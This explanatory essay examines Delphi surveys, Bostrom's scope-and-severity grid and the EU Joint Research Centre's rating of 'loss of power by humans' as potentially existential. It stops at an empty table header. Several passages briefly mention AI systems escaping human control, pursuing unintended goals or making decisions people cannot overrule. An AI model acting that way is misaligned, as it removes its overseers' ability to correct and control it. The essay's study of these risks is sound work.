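# Delphi surveys of long-term risks, and whether a loss of human power would be existential

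## What a Delphi survey is and what it means to rate a long-term risk

*Risks on the Horizon* (2024), a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, includes a survey in which 92 participants rated 40 risks by how many people each would affect and how badly. Three came out as potentially existential for humanity: environmental degradation, environmental disasters, and "loss of power by humans".

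A loss of human power is a less obvious candidate for a list of existential risks than environmental collapse, because people could lose power and go on living. Whether it belongs on the list depends partly on how the survey produced its ratings and partly on what "existential" means.

The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. Foresight teams use such surveys to rate risks for which there are no statistics. Foresight means exploring several possible futures in a structured way, rather than predicting one.

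### Why ask experts at all

Most everyday risks can be estimated without a panel of experts. An insurer can estimate how many drivers will crash next year by counting last year's crashes and adjusting for the trend. This works because crashes are frequent and next year's roads will be much like this year's.

Counting past events does not work for the largest risks. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Bostrom (2013) distinguishes natural risks from those that humans create, such as advanced biotechnology or machine intelligence. Humanity has lived with asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which is decent evidence that they will not cause human extinction in the next hundred, and scientists have impact records and models to support this. Humanity has no track record of surviving the dangers it creates. People also cannot consult a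 record of past human extinctions, because an extinction would have left no one to consult it.

A good scientific model helps less than one might hope. Suppose that an analysis A gives a disaster X a very small probability. The analysis may contain a hidden mistake, so the overall probability has two parts:

P(X) = P(X | A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

In an invented example, an analysis puts the probability of a disaster at one in a million. There is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is flawed, and if it is, the probability of the disaster is one in a hundred. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in 100,000 to the total risk, ten times the original estimate. Bostrom makes this point about risks with low probability and high stakes, where most of the danger may come from the possibility that the reassuring calculation is wrong. People have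 to judge how likely an unnoticed mistake is, because no data set contains that probability.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) sorted the material that decision-makers use by how much evidence supports it. Knowledge is highly confirmed, speculation has little or no support, and opinion is the broad middle, where there is some basis for belief but not enough to call it knowledge. Dalkey objected to the habit of dismissing everything short of knowledge as mere speculation, and he meant Delphi for opinion. He was much less confident about speculation and doubted whether refining it helps decision-makers. He thought long-range forecasting lies "at least within the area of opinion, and possibly worse".

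A rating of what might happen to humanity over all future generations probably belongs on the "possibly worse" side, so only a modest case for a Delphi survey of such risks is defensible. Governments will act on somebody's opinion about these risks anyway, and the survey at least collects opinions in an orderly way and shows how far they differ.

### How the survey runs

The organisers first choose a panel of people with relevant knowledge and write a questionnaire. Each panelist answers it alone and, in many designs, gives reasons. The organisers then summarise the answers without names. For numerical answers, they usually report the median, which is the middle answer when all are ordered by size, and the two quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters. The panelists read the summary and the reasons, then answer again, and may change their answers or keep them. After the last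 round, the organisers compute a final group answer, and careful organisers also report how much disagreement remains.

In an invented example, seven panelists estimate how many days a city could feed itself if all deliveries stopped. Their answers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10 and 60, so the median is 5 and the quartiles are 3 and 10. The panelist who answered 60 now learns that she is far from everybody else. She may have misread the question, in which case she corrects her answer, or she may be the only one who knows about a large grain store at the harbour. If she mentions the store in her reasons, the others can raise their estimates in the next round. But if the organisers circulate only the numbers, the others never hear about the grain, and she may well give in to a majority that knows less than she does.

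Early Delphi surveys at the RAND Corporation, the American research institute where the method originated, allowed for this. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires in which the organisers invited everyone whose answer fell outside the middle half of responses to defend or reconsider it.

In his 1968 experiments, Dalkey used questions whose answers he could look up. Students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, or how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. They didn't know the answers but knew enough to make an informed guess. Between rounds they saw the group's median and quartiles. First guesses at the same question often differed by a factor of ten thousand. Dalkey reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968)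 that in most such exercises the spread then shrinks from round to round. However, a panel can also converge on a wrong answer.

Each feature of the procedure is a remedy for something that goes wrong when experts sit around a table.

Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people. In a meeting, the person who talks most tends to shape the result, and Dalkey noted that there is very little correlation between how hard people press their views and how much they know.

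Controlled feedback means that the organisers decide what passes between the panelists. It is meant to reduce what Dalkey called noise, which is talk that serves the interests of individuals or the group without helping to solve the problem. But it also gives the organisers considerable influence over what the panel hears.

Dalkey counted repetition and feedback as one feature, but they are worth separating because an organiser can show people the group's answers without asking them again. Repetition guards against hasty first answers. An expert who overlooked something gets another chance, and since nobody knows what she wrote before, she can change her mind without embarrassment.

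Finally, the group's answers are summarized with a statistic such as the median, so participants don't have to agree. Every answer is counted, including the unpopular ones, and dissenters aren't pressured to give way as they are in a committee that has to produce one text.

The median is also always at least as close to the truth as at least half of the panelists' answers, however those answers are distributed. To prove this, call the true answer T and the median M. If T is above M, everyone who answered M or less is at least as far from T as M is, and those people make up at least half of the panel. If T is below M, the same is true of everyone who answered M or more. An organiser who cannot tell the better experts from the worse ones therefore does at least as well, in this sense, by taking the median as by picking one expert at random.

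Dalkey called this a very weak statement. If all panelists err in the same direction, the median does too, and a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members. The proof also applies only when the answers are numbers, or at least have a fixed order, and there is a true answer to compare them with. It doesn't cover the European study, where the Joint Research Centre treated the most common answer as the group's judgment.

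### From RAND to the web

Delphi dates from the early Cold War. According to *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, a history column on the German technology news site heise online, RAND published a study in November 1951 for which it had asked seven experts by questionnaire how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to damage the United States beyond repair. One expert answered 167 and another 367. Dalkey dated the decisive addition, repeated questioning with controlled feedback, to his 1953 work with his colleague Olaf Helmer.

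A decade later, Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described the method's purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". The name refers to the Greek oracle, which Dalkey found somewhat misleading because little about the procedure is oracular. By 1969 he guessed that well over a hundred Delphi studies were complete, running or planned, most of them industrial forecasts of new technology.

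RAND, which invented Delphi, also published one of the harshest critiques of it. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and lacked scientific validation, and that organisers should replace it with more rigorous questionnaires. In a historical study, Daye (2018) raises a narrower doubt about the word "consensus". Delphi's creators treated it first as a technique, then as a scientific method and finally as a tool. Daye argues that when Delphi is used as a tool, its most common form, nothing justifies assuming that converging answers amount to a consensus. The doubt is reasonable, since answers may converge because panelists persuade one another or because those with outlying answers get tired of defending them.

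The main change since then is the real-time Delphi, which does away with rounds. A survey run in rounds can take months, because the organisers have to collect all the questionnaires, summarise them and send them out again. In a real-time Delphi, the questionnaire stays open on a website for a set period. A participant logs in, answers a question and immediately sees how others have answered so far and what reasons they gave. She can come back and change her answer as often as she likes until the site closes, and the displayed result updates with every change.

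The European study used this form. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi survey of 272 AI experts, used the older form, with three rounds in late 2025.

The two forms differ in what participants see. In a survey with rounds, everybody who reaches the second round has seen the same summary of the first. In a real-time Delphi, the first person to log in sees almost no other answers, while the last sees nearly the whole panel's. Someone who visits only once has in effect taken an ordinary survey that also showed other people's answers. A real-time Delphi is therefore closer to a true Delphi survey when more participants return.

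### Likelihood, scope and severity

Rating a risk can mean at least three things, and ordinary talk of a "big" risk runs them together.

A village might draw its water from a well next to an old tank of heating oil. *Likelihood* is the probability that the tank leaks into the well within, say, the next ten years. *Scope* is the number of people who would suffer, across both space and time. If the oil stays in the ground, it also spoils the water for the villagers' grandchildren. *Severity* is how badly each person would suffer, from an unpleasant taste to a lasting illness. Each of the three can change without the others. Rust on the tank raises the likelihood, a second well for half of the houses reduces the scope, and a more poisonous liquid would raise the severity.

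Scope, severity and likelihood all matter for deciding what to do first. A one-in-ten chance of making 1,000 people ill and a one-in-a-thousand chance of making 100,000 people equally ill have the same expected harm, 100 people ill. Someone who considers only scope and severity will rank the second risk far above the first, and someone who considers only likelihood will do the opposite.

Bostrom defines the seriousness of a risk by its scope, severity and probability. The Joint Research Centre borrowed his framework but used "seriousness" for scope and severity alone. It did not ask its participants how likely any of the 40 risks was, or when it might strike, because it held that very serious risks call for preparedness whatever their probability. A risk's place among the three potentially existential ones therefore reflects how bad the participants thought the outcome would be, not whether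 they expected it. By contrast, the AI experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated probability as well as severity.

These ratings also differ in kind, because likelihood is a matter of fact, even when nobody can establish it, while severity is partly a matter of values. Bostrom says that nobody can judge how serious a risk is without first choosing a standard for measuring the loss. The choice hardly matters for an oil leak, because everyone agrees that illness is bad, but it matters a great deal for a loss of human power. There we have to decide whether a comfortable life in which other agents make all the important decisions is somewhat worse than ours or ruined, and an expert on disaster management has no special authority on that question. Dalkey had already warned that value judgments tend to be vaguer than factual ones and to lie closer to the speculative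 end of his scale.

### What "existential" means

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" prematurely, or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways.

In Bostrom's definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life" is broader than *Homo sapiens*, so it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed so much that a biologist would no longer class them as human. "Permanent" excludes dark ages from which humanity recovers, however long and miserable. "Desirable" makes the definition depend on values, since people have to decide which futures are worth wanting before they can tell whether one has been lost.

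Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes based on technological maturity, his term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. In extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realization, it reaches maturity in a form that is irreparably bad. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity in a good form but later ruins its prospects. Only extinction, which has received most of the attention, requires everyone to die.

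Bostrom classes some catastrophes that people survive as existential, alongside extinction, because he thinks most of what an existential catastrophe destroys lies in the future. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, that makes 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. The people alive today are a tiny fraction of that total, so a future that goes permanently and drastically wrong may lose nearly as much as a future without people. The argument assumes that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. Readers who reject this still have good reason to fear extinction, but less reason to treat lost potential as equally bad.

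*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys other definitions. A shorter one, in the glossary of the European study, mentions only the premature end of intelligent life from Earth. Under that definition, a loss of human power would count only if it ended in extinction. Bostrom's definition also covers the destruction of potential while people live on, so it leaves open whether losing power could itself be an existential catastrophe.

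## Where the list of risks comes from

A panel can rate only the risks on its questionnaire, and if one entry covers two different dangers, nobody can tell which one a panelist had in mind. The 40 risks in the European survey came from invented newspaper stories and group brainstorming, and the entry "loss of power by humans" acquired several meanings in the process.

### From weak signals to 40 risks

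The process began with horizon scanning, a regular search for early signs of change. Since 2021 the institutions of the European Union have shared a network of over 150 people who scan for such signs and send in observations from the margins of current thinking and planning. Experts then meet to discuss these and look for connections. When they agree that several observations together point to a real change, they call it a *weak signal*, and the Joint Research Centre does further research on whether it is plausible. One weak signal is "dream shaping", the use of sounds, gloves or virtual reality to try to influence people's dreams. Therapists could use it to treat nightmares, and some brands have experimented with putting advertisements into dreams.

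Professionals in disaster risk management then turned the weak signals into stories, working in groups of four to six. Each group chose one weak signal from a prepared set and received a second at random, because the organisers wanted the task to be as awkward as the real future. The group then imagined a world in which both had happened, invented a newspaper headline from it, and worked out how an enthusiast and an opponent would react.

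The Joint Research Centre wrote ten short news articles from these ideas. In one, a helmet launched in 2054 lets people talk to their pets, and 34 countries approve a bill to abolish the slavery of animals and plants. In another, Egypt receives the first shipment of sand from the Moon. The organisers wanted plausible worlds that would push people out of their usual thinking, not forecasts, and they concede that the logic of some stories is "a stretch".

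Each story became the centre of a *futures wheel*, a brainstorming method for tracing the consequences of a change. Participants write down the first effects of the change, then the effects of those effects, and finally the risks and opportunities that follow. In the story about talking to animals, one chain leads from the helmet to legal rights for animals, then to rules restricting what people eat, and finally to malnutrition. More than 60 participants produced ten wheels with over 350 chains. The researchers checked that each link followed from the one before, filled gaps, and grouped the chains into 44 broader developments, such as "Synthetic food replaces natural food" and "The old rule the world".

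A futures wheel is useful for finding consequences that a specialist in one field would overlook, but it does not show how likely they are, because each link only has to be possible. If each of three steps has a one-in-five chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a chance of less than one in a hundred. The risk at the end may still be likely, since it could come about in other ways, but the chain gives no reason to think so.

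In the last step, the researchers coded the workshop notes, meaning they sorted them into categories. The wheels contained 135 mentions of risks. The researchers merged similar ones into 40 risks and sorted these into ten clusters, such as "Lawless society" and "Social division". They used grounded theory, an approach in which researchers draw categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance. Afterwards they compared the result with the research literature, renamed some risks, and found no major gaps.

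That last check is weakened by how broad some of the labels are. Almost any illness in the literature would fit under "physical health issues", from the effects of bad diets to a new plague. Panelists pointed out that "armed conflicts" could likewise mean the wars now under way or a third world war, and that "cybercrime" could mean many small thieves or an operation run by a state. These differences matter a great deal when judging how many people a risk would affect and how badly.

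### How "loss of power by humans" got onto the list

"Loss of power by humans" belongs to a cluster called "End of dominance of humans", together with inefficient decision-making and a slow pace of technological innovation. The chapter on this cluster opens with two largely unrelated worries.

Some advocates of what the Joint Research Centre calls eco-democracy want legal rights for animals and ecosystems, which could go as far as equal legal standing for humans, animals and the environment. Many of the ways people now exploit nature would then become impossible.

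The other is about technology. People increasingly rely on AI to make decisions, and they may overlook its failures. If AI surpassed human abilities, it could shift the balance of power. The chapter mentions loss of control over AI, misuse of autonomous weapons, manipulation of people and effects on employment.

The rest of the chapter suggests that the entry on loss of human power comes from thinking about animal rights, although a reader who knows the debate about AI would probably assume it comes from worry about technology. In the results of the futures wheels, the only development explicitly connected with a loss of human power is better rights for animals. On this argument, if animals had political representation, societies would find it harder to reach agreement, and everyone would have to accept severe limits on how they treat other species or face legal consequences. AI also appears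 in the results, but as a source of hidden bias that leads to poor decisions, which is closer to the neighbouring entry on inefficient decision-making.

The development about animal rights comes from the story of the helmet, which was based on two weak signals. These were technologies for communicating with animals and artificial photosynthesis, a way of making fuel from sunlight, water and carbon from the air. None of the 20 weak signals behind the ten stories is about AI itself, but AI does appear in the stories. In one, people hand over decisions to digital avatars, which also answer their emails, until an avatar loses its owner a wine estate worth $2.6 million in a divorce case. The four developments that the researchers drew from this story were about business in virtual worlds, niche thinking, dependence on critical resources, and virtual democracy. None of the 44 developments is mainly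 about handing decisions over to AI.

Two other passages make sense only if the loss of power is legal. At the end of the chapter, the Joint Research Centre suggests that a loss of human power could help to mitigate climate change and allow ecosystems to recover. In its general conclusions, it describes a trade-off between the three risks identified as potentially existential. It says that protecting the environment by giving rights to nature would make it much harder to grow food, build houses and travel, and so might lead to "a loss of power by humans". This would be a strange way to describe AI escaping human control, since nobody expects nature conservation to cause that.

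The entry therefore covers at least three different events. A parliament might give rivers and animals legal standing. Officials might make worse decisions because they rely on AI advice they cannot check. Or AI systems might become so capable that people can no longer overrule them. Humans have clearly lost the power to decide only in the last case. When a river gains rights, humans write the law and argue the river's case in court, and a later parliament can repeal the law.

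The panel's comments show that participants thought of more than one of these events. They noted that people could switch machines off, and that humans would create any rights for animals or nature and could therefore limit the damage. These comments help, but the ratings still combine the different events. Suppose all panelists agree that uncontrollable AI would ruin human life and that animal rights would be bearable. If half of them think of AI when they read the entry and half think of animals, the results will show a divided panel even though everyone agrees about both events. The results could also show agreement between people who were rating different events.

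The wording changed again in July 2024, a month after the study came out, when a Joint Research Centre blog post listed the three potentially existential risks and called the third "the loss of human autonomy". Knowledge4Policy's *Risks on the Horizon Project*, a Commission web page last updated in January 2025, kept the original wording. Autonomy and power are different. A woman who lets an app choose her job and friends gives up much of her autonomy, even if other humans run the app and humanity is as powerful as before. A fishing fleet that a court bars from a spawning ground loses power over the sea, but its crew can still think for themselves and run their own lives. The panel rated "loss of power by humans", so its answers don't necessarily apply to a loss of autonomy.

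### What the panelists had to go on

According to the Joint Research Centre, participants had difficulty judging scope and severity without more context on each risk. The organisers had left this context out to avoid suggesting a specific version of a risk. They had tested the questionnaire beforehand by asking people from different backgrounds to think aloud and put the questions in their own words, and had revised unclear wording. They are considering adding more context if they repeat the survey.

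The organisers had a fair reason for leaving out a description, since one that mentioned runaway AI would have drawn every answer towards runaway AI. But panelists who get no description still have to imagine something, and the organisers then don't know what they imagined. Splitting the entry into "animals and ecosystems gain legal rights" and "AI systems make decisions that humans cannot overrule" would have avoided the problem without steering anyone towards a particular rating. Otherwise, the organisers could have asked each participant to describe in one sentence what they had pictured.

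Participants could also suggest risks they thought were missing. The organisers judged that most of the suggestions (54) were narrower versions of risks already on the list. They counted only three as new: aliens, a shift in culture-based values, and the loss of cultural heritage. The organisers' broad categories made it hard for any suggestion to count as new, so the low number is weaker evidence that the list was complete than it appears. If a panelist had proposed nuclear war, for example, the organisers could have treated it as part of "armed conflicts".

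Several dangers prominent in the literature on existential risk have no entry of their own. A pandemic falls under "physical health issues", and an asteroid impact would count as an environmental disaster, if at all. This is partly because scanners look for what is new, and people have long known about asteroids, and partly because the study aimed to find risks relevant to the European Union. The 40 risks include the loss of the Union's leadership in green technology, civil wars in the Union and powerless Union institutions. The three potentially existential risks came from this list, and a panel with a different list might well have picked others.

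### A list built from the literature

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* took its list from the AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Slattery and colleagues had collected 1,725 risks for the database from 74 existing frameworks that list and classify the risks of AI. The database sorts these risks into seven groups and 24 narrower categories, and the experts rated the 24 categories.

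| Group | Number of categories |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 |
| Privacy and security | 2 |
| Misinformation | 2 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 |
| Human–computer interaction | 2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 |

In this survey, all the experts saw the same definition of each category before they rated it, though they could disagree with it. "Power centralization", for instance, came with an explanation that AI could concentrate power and resources in the hands of those who own or have access to powerful systems.

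Some categories overlap despite their definitions. One covers people who use AI for cyberattacks or weapons. Another covers dangerous capabilities of the AI itself, such as deception or skill in designing weapons, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accidents, or the system's pursuit of goals that humans did not intend. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The database assigns each documented risk to the best-fitting category, but an expert worried about biological weapons can raise her rating in both, so adding the ratings would count the same worry twice.

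The categories are also still broad. The one for weapons and cyberattacks ranges from national programmes for autonomous weapons to a single person misusing an off-the-shelf tool. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses broad categories because the experts already had to judge severity under two scenarios, as well as who was vulnerable and who was responsible, and a finer list would have been too much work.

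A risk can be on the list and still be hard to rate, as happened with the welfare of AI systems, meaning the possibility that the systems themselves could be harmed. The harm scale had been designed around people and institutions, so the experts had trouble applying it to this category, and some explained that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The organisers left these ratings out of their main charts and warned against reading the low scores as a judgment that the risk is unimportant. They think the survey probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

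A list built from the literature is unlikely to miss a well-known danger, and its definitions can draw on years of argument. But it can't include a danger that nobody has written down, and it is limited to the field it covers. The AI list, for example, includes environmental damage only as a consequence of AI. The European workshops weren't limited to one field, so participants could connect animal rights with food shortages and a loss of human power. Their results, however, depended on 20 weak signals and the ideas of about 60 people.

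The AI list also separates much of what the European entry combines. Overreliance covers people trusting AI systems more than they should, misalignment covers systems pursuing unintended goals, and power centralization covers a small group using AI to dominate everyone else. Experts can rate each risk separately, which makes their answers easier to interpret. However, these ratings can't simply be added up to get one for the loss of human power as a whole, because one course of events could involve all three risks.

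## The scales for scope and severity

The panelists in the European survey rated scope and severity by choosing from two short lists of words. A fixed rule then turned the most common answers into labels such as "existential". Both lists come from a grid that Bostrom drew in 2013.

### Bostrom's grid

The scope scale has five levels. A *personal* risk affects one person, such as a fatal car crash. A *local* risk affects a region or a distinct group, such as a genocide. A *global* risk, such as a thinning ozone layer, affects all of humanity or a large part of it. A *trans-generational* risk affects humanity for numerous generations, and a *pan-generational* risk affects all or almost all future generations. The Joint Research Centre's examples of these last two are demographic ageing and the destruction of cultural heritage, respectively.

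Severity has three steps. *Imperceptible* harm, such as the loss of one species of beetle, is barely noticeable. *Endurable* harm is significant but doesn't completely ruin people's lives, and the usual example is a dark age. *Crushing* harm, such as a painful, deadly plague, means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life.

Five steps of scope and three of severity make a grid of 15 cells. Bostrom reserves the word "existential" for risks with at least pan-generational scope and at least crushing severity. He says "at least" because both scales could go further. Scope could be *cosmic*, if a disaster also destroyed the rest of the reachable universe's potential to produce intelligent life. Severity could be *hellish*, if people ended up in a condition much worse than death. He mentions both steps only in a note, and the Joint Research Centre left them out. The omission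 doesn't change which risks count as existential, because "at least" already covers the extra steps, but it puts a quick, painless extinction in the same cell as endless torment.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) used an earlier, simpler version of the grid, with three levels of scope (personal, local and global) and two of severity (endurable and terminal). People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with it. A terminal disaster kills them or irreversibly cripples their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. Bostrom defined existential risks as those that are both global and terminal. His examples of terminal harm include some that people survive, such as a life sentence in prison and permanent enslavement.

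According to *A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the technology-ethics think tank IEET, Bostrom later added steps for generations to the scope scale because something can happen to every person without happening to humanity as a whole. Biological ageing would have counted as an existential risk on the 2002 grid, since everybody grows old and dies, which is global and terminal, even though humanity continues as new people are born.

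### From two answers to a label

Under the Joint Research Centre's rule, a risk is globally catastrophic if its scope is global or wider and its severity is endurable or worse. It is existential only if its scope is pan-generational and its severity is crushing.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | no label | globally catastrophic | existential |
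| Trans-generational | no label | globally catastrophic | globally catastrophic |
| Global | no label | globally catastrophic | globally catastrophic |
| Local | no label | no label | no label |
| Personal | no label | no label | no label |

The eruption that buried Pompeii, for example, was local and crushing, so it counts as neither globally catastrophic nor existential. The Covid-19 pandemic was global, but its severity is harder to classify because it killed millions of people while most of those infected recovered. It counts as globally catastrophic whether we call it endurable or crushing. An asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs would be pan-generational and crushing, and therefore existential, if it left no human survivors.

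The pandemic is hard to rate because the scale allows only one answer for a population whose members fare very differently. Bostrom acknowledged this in 2002, when he classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable for humanity but potentially terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups.

The asteroid raises a different difficulty, because extinction leaves no later generations to suffer from it. Bostrom counts the generations that a disaster prevents from existing, but a panelist who takes "affected" literally might count only the people alive at impact. She would then answer "global", and human extinction would be classified as globally catastrophic rather than existential.

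### Two meanings of "existential" in one study

In the study's grid, "crushing" covers both death and completely ruined lives. The short definition in the Joint Research Centre's glossary doesn't fit this grid, because it leaves out the destruction of humanity's potential. If every future generation survived in misery, the outcome would be existential under the grid but not under the glossary. The three potentially existential risks got their label from the grid, so the label doesn't imply that the panel thought they would end in extinction.

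The Joint Research Centre also changed the wording of "crushing" from Bostrom's permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life to "completely ruining life". Bostrom's categories overlap, because a drastic reduction that falls short of complete ruin fits both "endurable" and "crushing". The new wording removes the overlap, but it also means that a harm people survive must be worse to count as "crushing". Someone who thinks that a loss of human power would make life permanently and drastically worse, but not worthless, should answer "crushing" on Bostrom's scale and "endurable" on the Joint Research Centre's.

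Bostrom's grid has a similar problem with his own definition. One of his existential scenarios is *plateauing*, in which progress stops permanently at a level perhaps somewhat higher than today's but far below what humanity could have reached. Bostrom describes this, like all his existential scenarios, as pan-generational and crushing. But people in that scenario might live a little better than we do, and few panelists would call the harm to them crushing.

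Plateauing belongs in the existential cell only if severity means how far life falls short of what it could have been. A panelist who hasn't read Bostrom will probably take severity to mean the harm people would feel. If so, a survey with these scales will identify miserable futures much more reliably than comfortable ones in which humanity has lost most of its potential.

### Why the steps are hard to use

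"Endurable" covers a very wide range of harm, from a nuisance to a dark age, because the step below it is for harm that people barely notice and the step above it is for death and ruined lives. An endurable harm needs only global scope to count as globally catastrophic, which helps explain why 29 of the 40 risks did. Loss of privacy, financial bubbles and price-fixing by cartels share this label with armed conflicts. The Joint Research Centre concedes that the category is "rather wide" and notes that ten of the 29 risks were more serious than the rest because their scope was trans-generational.

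It also took the absence of insignificant risks as evidence that its method was robust. This is weak evidence, because people who come to a workshop to look for risks are unlikely to propose anything as minor as the loss of one beetle species. In practice, the panel was choosing between two steps of severity. It may have favoured the milder one, "endurable", because that was the middle of the scale's three steps. JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, lists "centering bias", the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, among the known flaws of risk charts.

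The steps have an order but no fixed distance between them, which makes this an *ordinal* scale. Crushing harm is worse than endurable harm, but the scale doesn't show how much worse. The steps of scope are also uneven, since "local" could mean a village or a country of more than a billion people.

The grid therefore clearly ranks two cells only if one is at least as high as the other on both scales. In 30 of the 105 possible pairs, one cell has the wider scope and the other the greater severity. The labels rank some of these pairs anyway, sometimes strangely. Most people would surely think genocide worse than a thinning ozone layer with endurable effects. But the thinning ozone layer counts as globally catastrophic because it is global, while genocide, the standard example of a local risk, gets no label even though it is crushing.

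A crushing risk is "existential" if its scope is pan-generational and "globally catastrophic" if its scope is only trans-generational. The underlying idea, which Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh explain in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, is that an existential catastrophe cuts off recovery and future development, while humanity can still recover from other global catastrophes.

The distinction is clear but hard to apply, because it requires foresight over very long periods. Another billion habitable years on Earth would allow 40 million generations of 25 years each. A catastrophe whose effects lasted 10,000 years, about twice as long as recorded history, would affect 400 of them, or 0.001%, and so would be trans-generational. To answer "pan-generational", a panelist has to believe that the damage would reach almost all the other generations too. Experience with floods and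 earthquakes helps little with that judgment. Bostrom himself says that humanity is less likely to stay stuck at one level over longer periods, because it will probably either break out or die out. Some panelists may have meant only "for a very long time", and they could reasonably have chosen either answer.

Many entries on the list are broad, which adds to the difficulty. The panelists said that a short interruption of food supply would be endurable, but that a long one could lead to famine, civil war or the collapse of governments. They also said that corruption is easier to endure when it stays local, so the answer about severity can depend on the answer about scope. A panelist might also rate the scope of a common version of a risk and the severity of its worst version, in which case her two answers together would describe an event she never had in mind.

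Some governments deal with this by specifying in advance which version of a risk to rate. In the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, officials rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. The European survey gave no such instruction. It also didn't ask about likelihood, so panelists had no obvious reason to prefer a plausible version to an extreme one.

### Criticism of risk matrices and the replies

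Engineers and managers have argued for years about risk matrices, which resemble Bostrom's grid. A *risk matrix* is a table with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of these tables and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and it can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

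An invented example shows how that last error happens. A company treats a probability as high if it is above 50%, and a loss as high if it is above €50 million. It rates a risk as low if neither is high, and as medium if only one is. It would therefore rate a 40% chance of losing €40 million as low and a 10% chance of losing €70 million as medium, although the expected loss is €16 million in the first case and only €7 million in the second.

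Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than random choice when the more severe risks are less likely. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains his argument, notes that this pattern is common, because many organisations face frequent small problems and rare large ones.

Bostrom's grid doesn't include likelihood, so these calculations don't carry over directly. But total harm is roughly the number of people affected multiplied by the harm to each, so the same reversal can occur. Cox's complaint about ambiguity applies too. He argued that severity categories require subjective interpretation, and that two users can give opposite ratings to the same risk.

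Cox's criticism weakens the label "globally catastrophic" much more than "existential". Eight to Late describes how he went on to propose a minimum standard called *weak consistency*, which requires every risk in the top category to be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The existential cell meets this standard because it is the highest cell on both scales, so a panelist who places two risks correctly can't put the smaller one there and the larger one among the risks without a label. She can still misplace a risk, especially when she has to decide whether it affects many generations or almost all of them.

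Cox and Krisper disagree about the remedy. Cox recommended using matrices with caution and explaining the judgments behind them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, listed 24 problems and proposed replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods that use ranges of values. That is good advice for a factory with years of accident records, but for a loss of human power, experts would have to invent the numbers. A wide range would at least show their uncertainty, though it would not be based on better evidence than the word "crushing".

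Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, point out that most theoretical criticism concerns matrices with numbers, and that researchers have written little about those that use only words. They also ran two online experiments in which 2,699 participants answered questions about hypothetical floods after seeing either a matrix or a short text. The matrix wasn't always better understood than the text. People understood it better when its labels grew as fast as the quantities they represented, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5.

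The organisers of a future survey of long-term risks could apply this idea to scope by printing a rough number of people or generations beside each step. Severity is harder to put into numbers, but they could at least split "endurable" into several steps, as the AI expert survey did with its five-level scale of harm.

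## How individual answers became the label "existential"

The rule for labelling a risk needs one answer on scope and one on severity. Panel members often disagreed on each, so the label also depends on how the Joint Research Centre reduced their answers to one for scope and one for severity. This mattered a great deal for "loss of power by humans", because half of the panel rated the harm as crushing and half as milder.

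### The survey and its panel

The company 4CF hosted the real-time Delphi on its web application. The organisers sent it to a broad range of experts, networks and organisations. Of the 92 participants, 68 answered every question. Among all 92, 45% worked in the public sector, 28% in academia, 12% in the private sector, and 14% in non-governmental or other organisations. About 62% had at least five years' experience dealing with risks.

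A complete questionnaire contained 80 ratings, one of scope and one of severity for each of the 40 risks. The organisers kept the survey short to encourage responses, but about a quarter of the participants still left it incomplete.

The Joint Research Centre does not report how many participants returned to revise their answers. For comparison, *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021) describes a real-time Delphi in which 110 experts assessed how Covid-19 would affect European football. The analysis included only participants who had returned at least once, so all of them had a second chance to look at the group's answers.

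The Joint Research Centre also concedes that its method was "somewhat biased", because it asked people to concentrate on risks that seem catastrophic or existential. Participants who know what the organisers are looking for may well rate doubtful cases higher than they otherwise would.

The organisers took the *mode*, or most common answer, on each scale. They then looked up the two modes in the grid to find the label, ignoring all the other answers.

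### Five risks and their labels

The table shows the three risks that the Joint Research Centre called existential, and two that it called globally catastrophic although most of the panel rated them crushing.

| Risk | Most common scope | Most common severity | Label under the rule | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
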